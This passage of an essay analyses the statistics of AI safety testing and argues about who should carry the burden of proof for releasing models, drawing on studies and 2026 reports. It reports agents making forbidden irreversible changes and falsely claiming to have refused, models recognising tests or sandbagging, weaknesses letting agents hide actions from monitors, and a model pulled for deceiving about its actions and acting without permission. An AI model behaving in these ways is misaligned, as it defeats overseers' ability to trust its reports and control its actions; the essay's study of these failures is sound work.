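To keep the chance of false certification below 5%, testers need 299 prompts without a failure if the true failure rate is 1 in 100, 2,995 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 if it is 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold cut in the rate takes about ten times as many tests. The company with the pharmacists' assistant would need about 300,000 answers without a mistake, nearly a third of the questions it expects in a year. Whether 5% is a sensible limit depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

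The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, so none is big enough to test for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. She calculated her percentages from the size of each suite and assumed rates of harm, and she points out that published estimates of the real rates are scarce. Different assumptions would change her percentages but not the general pattern.

Companies also often claim that a new model is safer than the last one, and showing this takes more tests than bounding one model's failure rate. Testers would need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%.

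### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur argues that these tests are informative about common harms, contrary to critics who conclude that they are close to worthless. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and another does so 0.5% of the time. Over 520 prompts, the worse model has about a 0.5% chance of a clean record, and the better one has about a 7.4% chance. A clean record is therefore nearly 14 times as likely from the better model, which makes it strong evidence for the lower rate of harmful answers.

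If both models were ten times safer, with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the worse one would have a 59% chance of a clean record and the better one a 77% chance. A clean record would then be only 1.3 times as likely from the better model. This is very weak evidence, because either model would probably give no harmful answers in the test.

Kaur also compares a clean record with a record containing exactly one harmful answer. When the worse model's rate is 0.1%, one harmful answer in 520 is 1.5 times as likely from the worse model as from the better one, which makes it stronger evidence than a clean record. When the worse model's rate is above about 1 in 750, the clean record is the stronger evidence, so Kaur says that a clean record can outweigh a reproduced failure.

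That summary is a little misleading. When the worse model's rate is 1%, a single harmful answer in 520 is about seven times as likely from the better model, because the worse one would probably have given several. A clean record also favours the better model at that rate, so neither result outweighs the other. In a test of this size, the two results favour different models only when the worse model's rate is below about 1 in 375, and the clean record is then the stronger evidence only in the narrow range between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. Kaur mentions in the paper, but not in the abstract, that which model a single failure favours depends on the rate.

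Whatever the rates, a single harmful answer is also a witness for the claim that the model can give one.

Kaur calculates how rare a harm can be before testing stops being useful. She assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. She also supposes that one of two models has twice the harm rate of the other, and that a clean record should at least double the odds that the tested model is the safer one. Testing can meet that standard only if the worse model's rate is above about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, she thinks the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below that threshold, because nobody has measured those rates.

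The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about money and effort, and automated tests may well make it obsolete. With a million independent trials and no failures, a company could support a claimed failure rate as low as about 1 in 720,000. But it is hard to make trials independent, and it gets harder as the number of prompts grows.

### Concluding that a model can't do something

Companies often cite clean records to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the ICML machine-learning conference, treats this as a statistical test. The tester picks a threshold, such as succeeding in 1% of attempts, and asks whether the results would be surprising if the model's true success rate were at least that high. If the model never succeeds, this gives the rule of three again. With one success, the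 3 becomes about 4.7, and with two, about 6.3. A model that succeeds once in 520 attempts therefore has an upper bound of about 0.9%. The company can still claim that the rate is below 1%, but it can no longer say that the model can't do the task.

Testers usually look for several abilities at once, which makes an error more likely. If they run ten tests and each has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring an ability absent, the chance of at least one error can be as high as 40%, even if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction, one of those that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten abilities, each test is allowed a 0.5% chance of error, and the 3 in the rule of three becomes 5.3. This raises the bound after 520 failures from 0.57% to about 1%.

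They also suggest sequential testing, in which the tester recalculates after every trial how much better one hypothesis explains the results than the other, and stops once the answer is clear enough. They find that this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. Applying their methods to published evaluations, they report that several widely cited findings of "no dangerous capability" were based on too few trials to support the thresholds in the accompanying policy claims.

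A similar mistake can happen in uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. Readers may take a finding of no significant difference to mean that the AI adds no danger, but small studies often find no significant difference even when the true difference is large. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend equivalence testing, where researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then have to show that the true effect is smaller. They also recommend making the study large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be concerning, which they suggest could be a fivefold improvement. If ten novices attempt a dangerous task with an AI's help and all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on their success rate is still about 26%.

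### An agent that does damage one time in six

The tests so far cover only the text a model writes, but an agent can also change things. In the preprint *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems. Each run started with a fresh database. Afterward, a program compared the database with its starting state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task. Khurdi ran nine models a total of 2,128 times, repeating each task at least eight times per model and some tasks 32 times.

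In one task, the agent handles a change request that needs a board's approval, so it should stop and wait. Models from all six families in the study sometimes went ahead anyway. No model did so every time, and the highest rate of damage for any model on any task was 12 runs out of 16.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model Khurdi tested, did damage on only that one task, in 5 of 32 runs, or about 16%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no damage in k runs is 0.84375ᵏ. This is 84% for one run and a little over half for four, and it first drops below 5% at 18 runs. That number is uncertain because, with so few runs, the true rate of damage could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 33%. To get below 5%, a tester would need about 55 runs at the low end but only 8 at the high end. Eighteen clean runs also wouldn't rule out less frequent damage, since an agent that does damage one time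 in ten gets through 18 runs cleanly 15% of the time.

Khurdi planned the study in advance and counts the Opus runs as exploratory, because the plan left the most advanced models out of the main comparison. In that comparison, which used the four models involved in developing the tests, one run missed the problem 80% of the time on average across 13 combinations of model and task. For the three models Khurdi kept back for a proper check, the average was 57.5%, but across only five combinations, fewer than the eight the plan required.

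The title *No Task Fails Every Time* is a universal negative, and Khurdi is careful with it. For any one combination of model and task, a single clean run proves that the agent doesn't fail every time. For combinations nobody has tried, the only evidence is the five damaging ones from the proper check. None of the five failed every time, which puts an upper bound of 45% on the share of damaging combinations that always fail. The rule of three would give 60%, but it is a poor approximation when n is this small. Khurdi also wrote the tasks so that agents would do damage sometimes rather than always or never, so the study is better evidence of what a single run can miss than of how often agents do damage in real offices.

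Khurdi concludes that testing before deployment "cannot certify an action-taking agent", and that the place to catch damage is when the agent is about to make a change. The advice is good, and it resembles the clamp on the drug pump, but the conclusion about testing is too strong. Khurdi's figures rule out certifying an agent on one run of each task, but they also show that repeated runs would find the problem. Someone who tests thousands of different tasks once each can still use the rule of three to bound the average failure rate across them, because each run is a fresh draw. But to learn whether the agent will wait for the board's approval, they have to try that task many times.

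The study also shows that a test record can look clean because nobody noticed the harm. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs and reported each time that it had refused to. A tester who read only what the agent wrote would have recorded 12 safe refusals. For the three models Khurdi held out, the checks that came with the simulated company scored 18 of the 20 damaging runs on this task as successes, because they covered only the parts of the database that the task mentioned.

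If a check catches only a fraction s of harms, the rule of three's upper bound on the harm rate after n clean runs becomes 3/(sn). A check that catches 2 harms in 20 has s equal to 0.1, so the bound is ten times as high, and 520 clean runs would show only that the rate is below about 6%.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the uses the safety claim covers. AI tests rarely meet this assumption, though in several cases people can estimate how much worse the bound gets.

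Testers often write a modest number of prompts and then reword each one many times. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the rewordings add less information than their number suggests. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each family of rewordings and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With families of ten and ρ equal to 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 274 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With families of 25 it would be about 2%. If the results within each family of ten were always identical, there would really be only 52 trials and the bound would be 5.6%. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate, but clustering always makes a clean record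 less informative.

She gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023. Of 328 test prompts, four got a response that the scorers judged worse than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. In one of the four cases, about half the responses were harmful. The rate per response is what matters to users, but nobody can calculate it from what Anthropic published.

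The test inputs also have to resemble the uses the claim covers. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 questions that real people had asked chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. She points out that her comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks' makers intended them to resemble what attackers ask, and they might be quite close, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with.

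To see what this does to the bound, suppose that the tests are a fair sample of 95% of what people will ask and that the other 5% is nothing like them. In the worst case, the system causes harm every time in the untested part. If c is the share of use that the tests cover, the bound becomes

c × 3/n + (1 − c).

With 520 clean trials this is about 5.5%, and with 100,000 it is still just over 5%. Extra tests of the same kind can't bring it below the untested share. A company can get below that share only by testing the remaining questions or finding a reason to think they are much like the tested ones.

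That reason is especially hard to find for the worst dangers, because testers have to rely on stand-ins such as questions about bioweapons, and a bound from such a test applies only to performance on the test. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but it might do considerably better on real tasks. Its test successes therefore show the least it can do, and nobody can be certain how much more it can do.

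The bound also applies only to the average failure rate over randomly chosen uses, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker who searches for failures will succeed. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets a model to explain how to make nerve gas. A test of 100,000 random phrasings has about a 90% chance of coming out clean, and the resulting bound of 0.003% would be correct. But once somebody finds the phrasing and posts it online, anyone can copy it and get the instructions.

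The best way to test for this is to search as attackers do, and Kaur's framework can account for such searches. Suppose a skilled team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against the acceptable model (90% against 10%). Getting evidence as strong as one such failure from random prompts would take about 4,400 of them when the dangerous model's rate is 1 in 1,000. But if the team breaks acceptable models 85% of the time, five failures in a row are weaker evidence than that single failure. We can therefore learn little about the strength of this evidence from a team's success rate against models in general.

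Kaur made up these percentages as illustrations. To measure the 90%, testers would have to try their methods on a model they know to be dangerous. Companies often build such models, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them. The number of trials is also easy to inflate. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made one attempt, and a second attempt requires a different person to start again. Ten such failed attempts would give a bound of 26% on the chance that a similar expert succeeds, but no bound for a better one.

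A model that recognises tests makes things worse. Suppose it realises that it is in a test with probability r and then behaves perfectly, but otherwise acts as it would in real use. It will then cause harm in tests at only 1 − r times the real rate, so the bound on the real rate is

3/((1 − r)n).

If the model recognises nine tests in ten, 520 clean trials bound the real rate at about 6% instead of 0.57%. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound and are as useless as Bostrom feared in his argument about the treacherous turn. The same formula applies when a model deliberately does badly on tests to hide an ability, a related problem that Vaccaro and colleagues mention.

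The formula assumes that the model has a separate chance of recognising each test. Kaur argues that if the model works out once that it is being evaluated and behaves well from then on, all its later good answers depend on that one decision and together can't provide more information than the decision did. Repeating the test wouldn't help, so testers would have to make the tests harder to recognise or look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the model chooses to do.

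Finally, the bound applies only to the system that was tested. If the company retrains the model or connects it to new software, the old trials are not samples of the new system's behaviour, so strictly, n goes back to zero. In practice most updates probably change little, but then the evidence for the new version is the old tests plus a judgment that the update didn't matter, and the rule of three doesn't measure how good that judgment is. Clymer and colleagues raise this problem even for GPT-2, because it is hard to rule out that somebody will later build software around it that makes it dangerous.

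Testing every version isn't always possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the inability to run evaluations constantly as one of their main difficulties. Studies with human volunteers can take months, while models change within weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past studies to learn how a model's scores on easy-to-run benchmarks predict its effect on people, and running a new study only as a spot check or when the prediction looks worrying. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the scores relate to danger in the same way for new models.

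### Aeroplanes and driverless cars

The same arithmetic applies to software that can crash an aeroplane. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion per flight hour, so by the rule of three, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show that software meets it. Even a thousand computers running at once would take more than 340 years. In a 1993 paper, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that nobody could establish such low failure rates for software by testing it.

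Butler and Finelli also considered getting around this by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli argued that showing the failures are independent would take as much testing as the original claim. Different programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their programs may fail on the same inputs. Kaur's threshold of 1 in 72,000 is lenient by aviation's standards, and she has reached much the same conclusion about AI as they did about software.

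Driverless cars are a better comparison because companies have now driven them far enough for the results to be meaningful. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, starts from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to go about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

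By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. Even if no one had died in those miles, cars as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one in four chance of driving that far without a death. So the distance was too short to settle whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers.

Waymo's 127 million miles can show a lot about injuries, because injuries are much more common than deaths. American drivers have roughly one police-reported injury crash every two million miles, so they would have around sixty over that distance. With that many expected crashes, a large difference would be hard to miss. Waymo says its cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The company did the comparison itself and chose where its cars would drive, but chance can't plausibly explain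 a gap that large.

This fits Kaur's point about common harms. Cars with 80% fewer injury crashes probably also cause fewer deaths, since the same mistakes cause both, but that is an inference from one kind of harm to another, and the miles driven don't establish it. The same kind of inference would be riskier for a chatbot, because a model that seldom insults its users isn't obviously less likely to help one of them make a weapon.

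Waymo's evidence also avoids some problems with AI tests. Its miles come from real use, so the test conditions are the real conditions, and other drivers rarely try to make its cars crash. But Waymo has updated its software many times during those miles, so the record supports a claim about today's cars only if the updates didn't make them more dangerous.

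## What follows for who should carry the burden of proof

Somebody had to decide whether Waymo's cars could carry passengers when there was much less evidence about them than there is now. When nobody has shown that a system is safe or that it is dangerous, such a decision depends on who carries the burden of proof. People on both sides of the argument about AI have tried to infer who should carry it from the claim that nobody can prove safety.

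### Two conclusions from the same premise

Defenders of AI developers argue that nobody can prove a system will never cause harm, so it is unfair to demand such proof, and developers may go ahead until a critic proves their system dangerous. Their opponents accept the same premise but conclude that nobody should release an AI system.

If proving that an AI system is safe is impossible, nobody should blame a company for failing to do it, but it doesn't follow that the company may release the system. A surgeon may be unable, through no fault of his own, to show that his new operation is safe, and the hospital can still refuse to let him try it on patients.

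The opposite argument has the same gap. "Nobody should release what nobody can show to be safe" is already a rule about who carries the burden, so using it to argue that developers carry the burden assumes the conclusion. And if showing that something is safe means proving it with certainty, the rule also forbids ordinary products such as ladders. Each argument needs a further premise that has nothing to do with whether safety is provable.

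One possible rule is that whoever acts should justify the action. A company that releases a model changes things for everyone else, so it should justify the release. But a government that blocks the release is acting too, and Narayanan and Kapoor want it to justify its restrictions to the people it restricts. Who counts as acting depends on what people regard as normal. Where medicines need a licence, a person selling an unlicensed pill has to justify the sale, but where they don't, an official who wants to ban the pill has to justify the ban.

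Another possible rule is that whoever holds the evidence should produce it. An AI company has the model, the training records, the logs of what its agents did and the staff who understand them, while an outside critic has only what the company publishes. This is a strong reason to ask the company for most of the evidence, but not all of it, because a government may know much more than the company about which weapons terrorists are trying to make.

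People also argue that developers should carry the burden because most of the people an AI system could hurt never agreed to the risk and earn nothing from it, whereas a climber who buys a cheap rope mostly risks his own life. That seems a good reason to ask more of the company than of the people it could hurt. But delay can also hurt people who didn't agree to it. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration complain that it has kept safe and effective medicines from patients, and that it took longer than Britain to approve a Covid vaccine. So this argument supports putting the burden on developers only if a bad release is likely to do more harm than waiting.

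Who carries the burden also affects what people try to find out. If critics carry it, a company is better off not looking for dangers in its own model, because critics could use anything it found. If the company carries it, the company has a reason to look, but mainly where it expects to find nothing. Someone other than the party supplying the evidence therefore has to check it.

### What courts do about impossible proofs

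Lawyers call a demand for proof that nobody could meet a *probatio diabolica*, Latin for "devil's proof". In the classic example, a man who claimed to own a field had to show that he got it from its owner, who got it from an earlier owner, and so on back to the first owner. Roman law solved this by making anyone who had held land in good faith for long enough its owner, so the claimant had to prove only a few years of possession.

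For a modern example, suppose a company patents a process for making something, and a rival starts selling the same product. The patent-holder would normally have to show that the rival used the patented process, but the process happens inside the rival's factory. The court's two usual remedies are to presume that the rival used the patented process unless the rival shows otherwise, or to give the patent-holder a right to get information from the rival, known as discovery.

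The difficulty of proof does not decide who wins in either example. The remedies change who has to supply the evidence, who has access to it, or what has to be proved.

An outside critic of an AI company is in much the same position as the patent-holder. She may suspect that a model is dangerous, but the evidence is on the company's computers. Presuming danger until the company shows otherwise would help her, and so would giving her access to the evidence. A developer who has to show that no input will ever lead to harm is more like the man with the field, because he could never finish checking. It is more sensible to ask him to prove something else, such as a limit on how often a certain kind of harm will happen among certain users.

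The comparison with the field is limited because ownership is whatever the law says it is. Lawmakers can decide that ten years' possession makes somebody an owner, but they can't make a model harmless by deciding that a thousand clean tests are enough. If they replace the unprovable claim with a provable one, they still have to ask how much of the original danger the new claim doesn't cover.

### The 2023 proposal

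In 2023, a proposal to put the burden of proof on companies circulated among people working on AI safety. Its author objected that when the teams testing a model for dangerous abilities found nothing wrong, everybody treated it as safe. The author wanted companies to supply evidence that their models were safe and a government or government-approved body to review it, much as drug companies have to satisfy the FDA.

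The author had in mind a standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A company might meet it, for example, by understanding a model's internal workings well enough to explain why particular inputs produce particular outputs. The author admitted that nobody yet knew what evidence would be good enough, and didn't claim that such a system was more likely than not to come about.

One critic objected that the rule amounted to a ban on AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like and no company could comply if officials enforced the rule as written. If they didn't, the critic expected the result to be worse than useless. Companies might have to submit thousands of pages that only firms with large compliance departments could produce, or prove some narrow fact, such as that a model will never print a racial slur, which has little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

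Who must show something and how strongly they must show it are separate questions. Prosecutors carry the burden in a criminal trial, and they regularly win even though they can't prove guilt with certainty. In a civil case, the claimant usually carries the burden but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. So a government can leave the burden on AI companies and ask for less than certainty. Another participant, who agreed with the proposal, suggested calling it a "burden of evidence" because "proof" makes people think of certainty.

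This reply answers the critic's original objection, but it doesn't settle how strong a company's evidence must be. Jurors can apply "beyond reasonable doubt" to a burglary because they know roughly what an ordinary doubt about a burglary looks like. Nobody has that kind of experience with a model that could help make a virus. If regulators set the standard so high that no company can meet it, the rule is a ban, as the critic said. If companies can meet it just by submitting enough paperwork, they don't really carry the burden of proof.

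Some people also objected that safety rules for houses and toys came after long experience of those things hurting people, so it is premature to demand the same of AI. Others replied that engineers now list hazards before they build, and that courts already hold manufacturers liable if they ignore an obvious danger. The objection is weaker now, after the break-in at Hugging Face, than it was in 2023, though it still applies to harms nobody has seen yet.

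### Asking for positive evidence

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes the missing standard. Regulators would list the kinds of risk they care about and set an acceptable level for each, and developers would have to show that their activities keep each risk below its level. Reporting that nobody found a problem wouldn't be enough. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock.

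These limits don't specify a time period. If 1 in 100,000 applies to each model, a company that releases ten models a year could create a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the combined risk from ten such companies could be about 1 in 1,000 a year. The paper's example from nuclear power is clearer, since reactor designers have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

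Tests alone couldn't support figures like these, so the paper proposed that regulators also consider other evidence, which might include the model's internal workings, how the company trained it, and the company's security and emergency plans. The paper also suggested a way to check whether a company's tools for looking inside models work. Testers would prepare a hundred models, an unknown number of which had learned to follow instructions only when they thought somebody was watching. All of them would give identical answers in the test, and the company would have to identify the deceptive ones. A company that could do this would have some idea of how likely its tools were to detect a deceptive model. Without that, a failure to find one means little. But the paper said that research on model internals had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

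It also treats poor understanding of a system as a risk in its own right. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after seals in a booster rocket failed. The seals had eroded on earlier flights that returned safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate, wrote that surviving this danger before was no guarantee for the next flight "unless it is completely understood". Under a rule like that, a developer gets less credit for a model's good behavior so far if they can't explain it.

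A weaker form of the objection that this amounts to a ban still applies. If no company can show that the chance of losing control of its newest model is below 1 in 100,000, none may go ahead with it. *Affirmative safety* accepts this, and agrees with the US standards agency, NIST, that development should stop while a system's risks are unacceptable and until somebody can manage them. The rule would therefore ban some systems, perhaps for a long time, though not GPT-2. Anyone who objects to the ban has to argue that the limit is too strict or that the danger is smaller than regulators think.

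### Working out the standard from the costs

Kaur derives a standard from the harm a company or regulator would do by releasing a dangerous model and the harm it would do by needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Let L be the first harm divided by the second. Let O be the odds, before any testing, that the model is dangerous, so that even odds give O = 1. Let Λ be the probability that a dangerous model would get a clean record, divided by the probability that an acceptable one would.

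After a clean record, the odds that the model is dangerous are O × Λ. Releasing it has the lower expected cost if those odds, multiplied by L, come to no more than 1. Rearranging gives

Λ ≤ 1/(L × O).

Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds that the model is dangerous. To justify release, a clean record must then be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. Kaur counts a model as acceptable if it causes harm half as often as the dangerous one. If their rates are 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 prompts, the acceptable model is 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, times as likely to get through any one prompt without harm. Each clean prompt multiplies the ratio by that factor, so it takes 915 clean prompts to reach 100.

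The middle column of the table gives Kaur's figures, and the last column applies the same formula to a much more serious mistake.

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Clean prompts needed if a missed danger costs 100 times a needless delay | If it costs 1,000,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 2,743 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 27,611 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 276,290 |

Making the mistake 10,000 times worse only triples the number of prompts needed, because that number depends on the logarithm of the mistake's severity. Making the harm 100 times rarer multiplies the number by about 100. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, which would meet the standard in the middle column for a harm rate of 1 in 100 but not for the two rarer rates.

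The same formula can settle who carries the burden of proof, although Kaur doesn't use it for that. If nobody has tested the model, there is no evidence either way and Λ is 1, so releasing the model is the better choice only if L × O is at most 1. With a cost ratio of 100, the probability of danger must be no more than 1 in 101. If the probability is higher than that, the company needs evidence before it can release the model; otherwise, the critics need evidence to stop the release.

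This answer depends heavily on the starting odds, which are what people disagree about. With the same ratio of 100, a regulator who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is dangerous would be satisfied after two clean prompts, while one who puts the chance at 90% would want 1,351. Even so, some sceptics would have to accept that developers should carry the burden. Someone who thinks the chance of danger is only 1 in 1,000 should still want evidence before a release if a missed danger would be more than 999 times as bad as a needless delay.

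If the possible harm is large enough, the formula can put the burden on developers however unlikely the danger is. Anyone could then block anything by imagining a sufficiently terrible outcome, which is Bury's problem with the donkeys on Sirius. To prevent that, the people who assert the danger have to give some reason for the starting odds they use. They needn't produce a witness, but they have to say more than that nobody can rule the danger out.

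A company that counted only its own losses would get too low a ratio, because it loses money from a delay while most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. Kaur's acceptable model also still causes half as much harm as the dangerous one. That may be a reasonable comparison for rude answers, but for a catastrophe the comparison would have to be with a model that almost never causes one. The arithmetic also assumes that the model doesn't recognise the tests.

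### A stated claim and a search for a witness

Another way to share the work is for the developer to state and support a claim with a definite scope while other people look for counterexamples. The makers of the pharmacists' assistant, for example, would have to justify their claim about dangerous pairs of medicines. Pharmacists, regulators and rival companies could then look for a question the assistant answers wrongly. Even if the claim allows a few mistakes, everyone can use a wrong answer to decide which medicines to ask about next.

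This gives each side a job it can do. The searchers only have to look for examples, and the developer can choose a claim it has evidence for. Regulators would still have to check that the claim covers the uses that matter, or companies would make claims that are easy to support but cover almost nothing.

This looks similar to the habit that the 2023 proposal criticized, since outsiders are again looking for something wrong. Under the old habit, the company's claim stood if they found nothing, but here the company still has to support its claim, and the failed search is only part of the support. How much the search adds depends largely on how much the company let the searchers see.

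The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a search of this kind. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its safeguards in production, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. The weaknesses were counterexamples to any claim that the monitoring was complete. OpenAI's statement that it has fixed them is a new claim, and for now the public has only OpenAI's word for it.

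Developers sometimes find a counterexample to a safety claim themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model designed for long tasks saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and later restored limited access. This is a good way to learn from a counterexample, provided the first one does little damage.

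### What companies require of themselves

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) puts the burden of proof on OpenAI. It classes a model's capability as "High" if the model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs them during development too.

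When tests don't settle which level a model has reached, OpenAI has tended to assume the higher one. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, a short Bloomberg item, that the company was already assuming in December 2025 that new models could pose a high risk. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it couldn't rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls. Three weeks later it decided that Astra was Critical, and then released it with restrictions on its hacking abilities. The precautions applied unless OpenAI could rule out the danger, so nobody had to find a witness before they started.

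OpenAI uses the same rule on a much smaller scale for alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch what the company's models do during training and testing. If an alert suggests a serious security breach, staff have 30 minutes to work out whether it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Putting the burden of proof on showing that an alert is false is workable here because a pause of a few hours does little harm compared with a break-in. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run that month until it had more evidence of alignment, and resumed it on 28 August.

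In September OpenAI extended the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, the guidelines cover only that stage of training, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. The guidelines also suggest that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set a level of recognition at which a run must stop.

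At about the same time, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had examples of misbehavior, so it didn't need a rule about doubtful cases to stop the release.

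By November the company had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to use by staff, and from there to the public. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes to test the containment. The weakness is that the company makes the safety claim, conducts most of the search for failures and judges the result. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An outsider who doubts the outcome has no obvious way to challenge it.

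In 2023 Anthropic took on the burden of proof by promising not to develop models above a certain level of danger until its security was strong enough to stop most thieves from stealing them. If it couldn't show this, it would have to pause. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still publishes its evidence, but a lack of adequate safeguards no longer necessarily stops development.

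It also still reports whether its models have crossed its danger thresholds. In June, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but it judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anyone who relies on that judgment is relying on an inability argument, and so on its premises about missed strategies and hidden abilities.

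Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that risk can never fall to "precisely zero" but that the right choices can make it very small. He also says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This condition for stopping is odd, because no series of failed methods could prove that no safe method exists. A company that wanted to be held to such a promise would do better to name the method it is relying on and say what would show that the method doesn't work.

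### What lawmakers might require

A company can drop its own rule, as Anthropic did, so people who want the burden to stay on developers usually want a law. In September, Lehane (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, and for state laws until Congress acts. Congress has done little so far, but Stanton (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026) expects it to do more when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

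The proposals differ a good deal in who would have to show what. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), would let the government block a model's release after determining that it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The government would have to establish the danger, and "imminently" sets a demanding standard. If nobody could tell whether the model was dangerous, the company could release it.

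In his November essay, Amodei proposes a stricter system. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and evaluators inside the companies would have about the same access as employees, similar to discovery in a lawsuit. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he also proposes letting the authorities block training or deployment when a model's abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The government would then need to show only that the model had passed a limit and that the safeguards hadn't kept up, not that anyone was about to get hurt. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed all the rules, so passing the tests wouldn't be enough to win a later lawsuit.

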